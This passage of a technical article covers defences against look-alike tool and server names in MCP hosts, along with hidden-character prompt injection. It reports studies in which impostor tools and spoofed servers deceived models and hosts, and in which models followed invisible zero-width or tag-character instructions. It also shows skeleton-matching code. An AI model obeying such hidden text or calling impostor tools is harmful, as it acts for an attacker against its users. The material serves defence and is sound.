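None of the three benchmarks gives a separate result for homoglyphs. The `_v1` names are close variants in plain ASCII, and the other two papers describe their tools only as similar or look-alike. The published figures therefore don't show whether a model would do better with a Cyrillic а.

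They also don't show how often people make the mistake, because Yang and colleagues used a program to handle the hosts' approval prompts and no person looked at the names.

Adding a second model as a guard helped little. Birhan and colleagues had a guard model inspect each tool's name, description and input format, with instructions to look for names that impersonate well-known tools. The attack's success rate stayed at 60% for all four models in that experiment. A guard that read only the user's request lowered it to 40%, but each model ran each of the five scenarios only once, so the drop is one run per model. Yang and colleagues tried two other defences, and both lowered the attack's success rate only on the OpenAI host, to 40% and 66.7%.

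An exact-match allowlist that contains only the genuine tool blocks the impostor even if the model chooses it, but the host should also leave unapproved tools out of the text that the model reads. Otherwise, the model may waste a step on a call that the allowlist will block.

### Characters that only the model receives

People and models can also read text differently when it contains invisible characters. Graves (2026), in *Reverse CAPTCHA*, asked five models from OpenAI and Anthropic trivia questions containing an invisible instruction to give a different answer. He wrote the instructions in zero-width or tag characters and collected 8,308 outputs.

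Without tools, the models followed the hidden instruction in 0.1% to 16.9% of cases, depending on the model. When they could run Python code, the range rose to 1.6% to 71.2%, because they could write a program to decode the characters. These averages include tests in which the prompt explained that hidden text was present or how to read it. Without such a hint, the models complied in at most 1.1% of cases without tools and 11% with them. The most susceptible combinations reached 98% to 100%, but only with both tools and a hint.

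An attacker who can only send an email usually can't add the hint to the prompt. A server's owner has a better chance, and Graves lists tool descriptions among the places where an attacker could put a hint.

His tests of hidden instructions show that models can act on characters a person cannot see, so an approval screen may show the user less than the model receives. He did not test whether invisible characters in a tool's name would lead a model to choose that tool.

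The results also varied by company. When the models had tools and hints, Claude Opus 4 followed every instruction in tag characters, while GPT-5.2 followed almost none of those but about 70% of the instructions in zero-width characters. An operator who tests one model cannot assume that another will behave the same way.

### Computing a skeleton

Software can detect many look-alike names before anyone approves them. The procedure comes from the Unicode standard UTS #39, *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (Unicode Consortium, latest edition 2026). The procedure converts each name to a form called a skeleton, and two names with the same skeleton probably look alike.

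RubyDoc.info's *Unicode::Confusable*, the documentation for a Ruby library based on Unicode 17, lists four steps. Here they are for the Cyrillic version of `read_file`:

```
name:                             r e [U+0430] d _ f i l e
1. decompose (NFD):               no change
2. remove ignorable characters:   no change
3. replace look-alikes:           U+0430 becomes U+0061
4. decompose again (NFD):         no change
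skeleton:                         read_file
```

The first step splits characters such as é into a letter and an accent, so that both spellings of `café_search` give the same result. The second removes zero-width characters, tag characters and direction controls. The third swaps each look-alike for a common replacement listed in a table published with the standard. The last step repeats the first, because a replacement may contain characters that can also be split.

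The procedure changes no characters in the genuine `read_file`, so its skeleton is also `read_file`. The two skeletons match, and the host can warn the administrator.

The table also covers some ASCII characters. It maps a capital I and the digit 1 to a lower-case l, so `Iist_labels` with a capital I has the skeleton `list_labels`. This works only if the host computes the skeleton before it converts the name to lower case. Otherwise the I becomes an i, which doesn't resemble an l. paultendo's *confusable detection without nfkc* describes a project that uses this order for the same reason.

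The four steps miss a right-to-left override followed by `elif_daer`, which displays as `read_file`, because removing the override leaves the letters in reverse order. The standard now has a further procedure that first puts the characters in display order, but the Ruby library lacks it, according to RubyDoc.info. The Rust code in codebrowser.dev's *confusable detection.rs* shows no step for removing ignorable characters, so it would probably treat `read_file` with a zero-width space as unrelated to `read_file`.

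A host should test its skeleton function with one name of each kind before relying on it.

### Mixed scripts

UTS #39 also describes a simpler test, which needs no list of known names. Unicode assigns every character to one or more scripts, such as Latin or Cyrillic. Digits, underscores and most punctuation marks are common to all scripts. A name passes if all its characters could belong to a single script.

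In `reаd_file`, the r is Latin and the а is Cyrillic, so the host flags the name for mixing scripts. The fake `сору` passes the single-script test because all four letters are Cyrillic and the test doesn't compare the name with `copy`. Languages that routinely combine scripts need an exception. For example, the standard treats the three scripts used in Japanese as a single system.

The table compares this test with two others. The skeleton test looks for a match among the genuine names `read_file`, `list_labels` and `copy`.

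| Name on the server's list | ASCII only | Mixed-script test | Skeleton test, four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| `reаd_file` with a Cyrillic а | Refuses | Flags | Flags |
| `сору`, all Cyrillic | Refuses | Passes | Flags |
| `read` U+200B `_file` | Refuses | Passes | Flags |
| U+202E `elif_daer` | Refuses | Passes | Passes |
| `Iist_labels` with a capital I | Passes | Passes | Flags |
| `read_file_v1` | Passes | Passes | Passes |
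| `поиск_pdf` ("PDF search" in Russian), an honest tool | Refuses | Flags | Passes |

The skeleton test works only if the host has the genuine name to compare. If no connected server offers `copy`, then `сору` matches nothing. To catch such names, a host can also flag any non-ASCII name whose skeleton is entirely ASCII, but this rule also flags some legitimate names. A Russian health app might name a tool `сахар` ("sugar"). Every letter in that word has a Latin look-alike, so the host would flag it as an imitation of the meaningless `caxap`.

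### A match should raise a question

The right time to compare skeletons is when a server lists a new tool:

```python
def look_alikes(new_name, known_names):
    s = skeleton(new_name)
    return [k for k in known_names
            if k != new_name and skeleton(k) == s]
```

`known_names` should include the approved tools on every server and the host's built-in tools. If the function returns anything, the host keeps the new tool switched off and shows the administrator both names with their code points. rurban's *C++ Identifier Security using Unicode Standard Annex 39* describes a proposed GCC compiler warning that likewise computes a skeleton for each new name in a program.

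It would be a serious mistake to use the same comparison in the gate:

```python
# Wrong: admits look-alikes of permitted names
if skeleton(name) in {skeleton(k) for k in ALLOWED}:
    run(name)
```

If the allowlist contains the genuine `read_file`, this gate accepts the Cyrillic version and passes it on unchanged, so the dispatcher runs the hostile tool.

Passing on the skeleton instead doesn't work. The standard's table replaces m with the letters r and n, which together look like an m. The skeleton of `send_email` is therefore `send_ernail`, a tool that no server offers. A programmer who tested the code only with `read_file` and `list_labels` wouldn't notice the problem, because neither name changes. The documentation of a Perl library on MetaCPAN warns that a skeleton is "not intended for display, storage or transmission".

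A third programmer might use the skeleton to look up the registered name. But `reset_modem` and `reset_modern` have the same skeleton, so a request for one could run the other. If the skeleton only triggered a warning, the match would just take a minute of the administrator's time. The project that paultendo describes drops the rule for m to avoid such false alarms.

The host should also compute skeletons afresh after each Unicode update, since the table of look-alikes can change.

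### What the approval screen shows

MCP's separate `name` and `title` fields help here, because the name can be plain ASCII while the title is in any language. This removes the homoglyphs and hidden characters from the string that matters to the gate. However, a hostile server also writes the title, and can call a deletion tool "Read a file". A host that shows only the title makes the deception easier, so it should show both:

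```
Tool:     re\u0430d_file
Title:    "Read a file" (supplied by the server)
Server:   Office files, https://tools.example/mcp
```

Displaying the Cyrillic letter as `\u0430` makes it obvious in a name that ought to be ASCII. Hidden characters in a name should appear as codes too. The same rule would make titles hard for many people to read, because a Russian title would become a string of codes, and some emoji and ordinary Persian words would have codes in the middle. For titles, a host can show codes only for direction controls and for invisible characters where the language doesn't use them.

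The best clue to a near-miss is the server it comes from. An administrator can't tell from the name who wrote `read_file_v1`, but can see that it comes from an unfamiliar server. Servers can imitate each other's names too, so each server should appear under a label chosen by the operator. In tests by Yang and colleagues, a server with a trusted server's name deceived all three hosts every time. Birhan and colleagues report an average success rate of 94.8% for look-alike servers, well above their figure for look-alike tools.

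These lines make the approval screen longer, and people who approve calls all day may stop reading it. That is a reason to ask once, when someone adds the tool to the allowlist, and to ask again only if its name, title, description or server changes.

### Curated registries

A registry is a public catalogue of tool servers. Its curators can check a new entry once for everyone and reserve well-known names for their owners. They can also compare the entry with thousands of existing tools, while a single host can compare it only with the few it has on record.

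The operator has to find out whether anyone does this work. Zhang and colleagues assume in their benchmark that an attacker can publish a malicious server through Smithery, one of the public catalogues, so a listing alone is not evidence of review. To select 304 of Smithery's most-used tools, they had to remove duplicates and tools that required payment or had unreliable connections, then test for themselves whether the rest did what their descriptions claimed.

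Curation delays new tools, and a strict registry may turn away small developers who can't easily prove who they are. The review also covers only the server's code on the day of the check, and the owner can change it later. A company can keep its own short catalogue instead, which is more work for its staff but leaves the decision with people who know what the tools are for.

### Names in other scripts

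The strictest of these remedies, ASCII-only names, suits people who write English. A developer in Tehran or Colombo has to translate each name or spell it in Latin letters, and different developers will spell the same word differently. The rule can also weaken security, because an administrator who seldom reads Latin letters is probably more likely to confuse two similar names in that script than in their own.

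Removing invisible characters can also damage a word. The Unicode Consortium gives a Persian example in which the same six letters mean "names of" without a zero-width non-joiner and "a letter" with one. The Malayalam word for "eyewitness" is wrong without the non-joiner, and the Sinhala spelling of "Sri Lanka" needs a zero-width joiner. Graves recommends filtering hidden characters before they reach a model but warns against stripping all of them for the same reason.

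A host can support such names by using the UTS #39 profile of characters for identifiers where security matters. The profile leaves out obsolete and invisible characters, among others, but keeps the ordinary letters of widely used scripts. Since Unicode 15 it has also left out the two joiners by default, and a host that wants them may allow them only where they normally change how a word looks. The profile still doesn't catch `reаd_file`, because it allows both Latin and Cyrillic letters, so the host also needs the skeleton and mixed-script tests.

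The rules for joiners are intricate and change between editions. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2025) allowed certain marks, such as vowel signs, on either side of the non-joiner in scripts like Arabic. The 2026 edition allows them only before it, so a name that passed under the 2025 rules may now fail. The 2025 edition also notes that most of the joiner sequences its rules permit in Tamil are visually confusable, and suggests that software be stricter there.

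An operator whose staff all read Persian can reasonably accept this extra work and permit Persian names on the company's own servers. Exact matching works as well with Persian letters as with Latin ones if the server and the allowlist use the same code points. ASCII names with Persian titles are more practical for a server that strangers will connect to. A host that uses Anthropic's interface or OpenAI's Chat Completions would have to rewrite a Persian name anyway.
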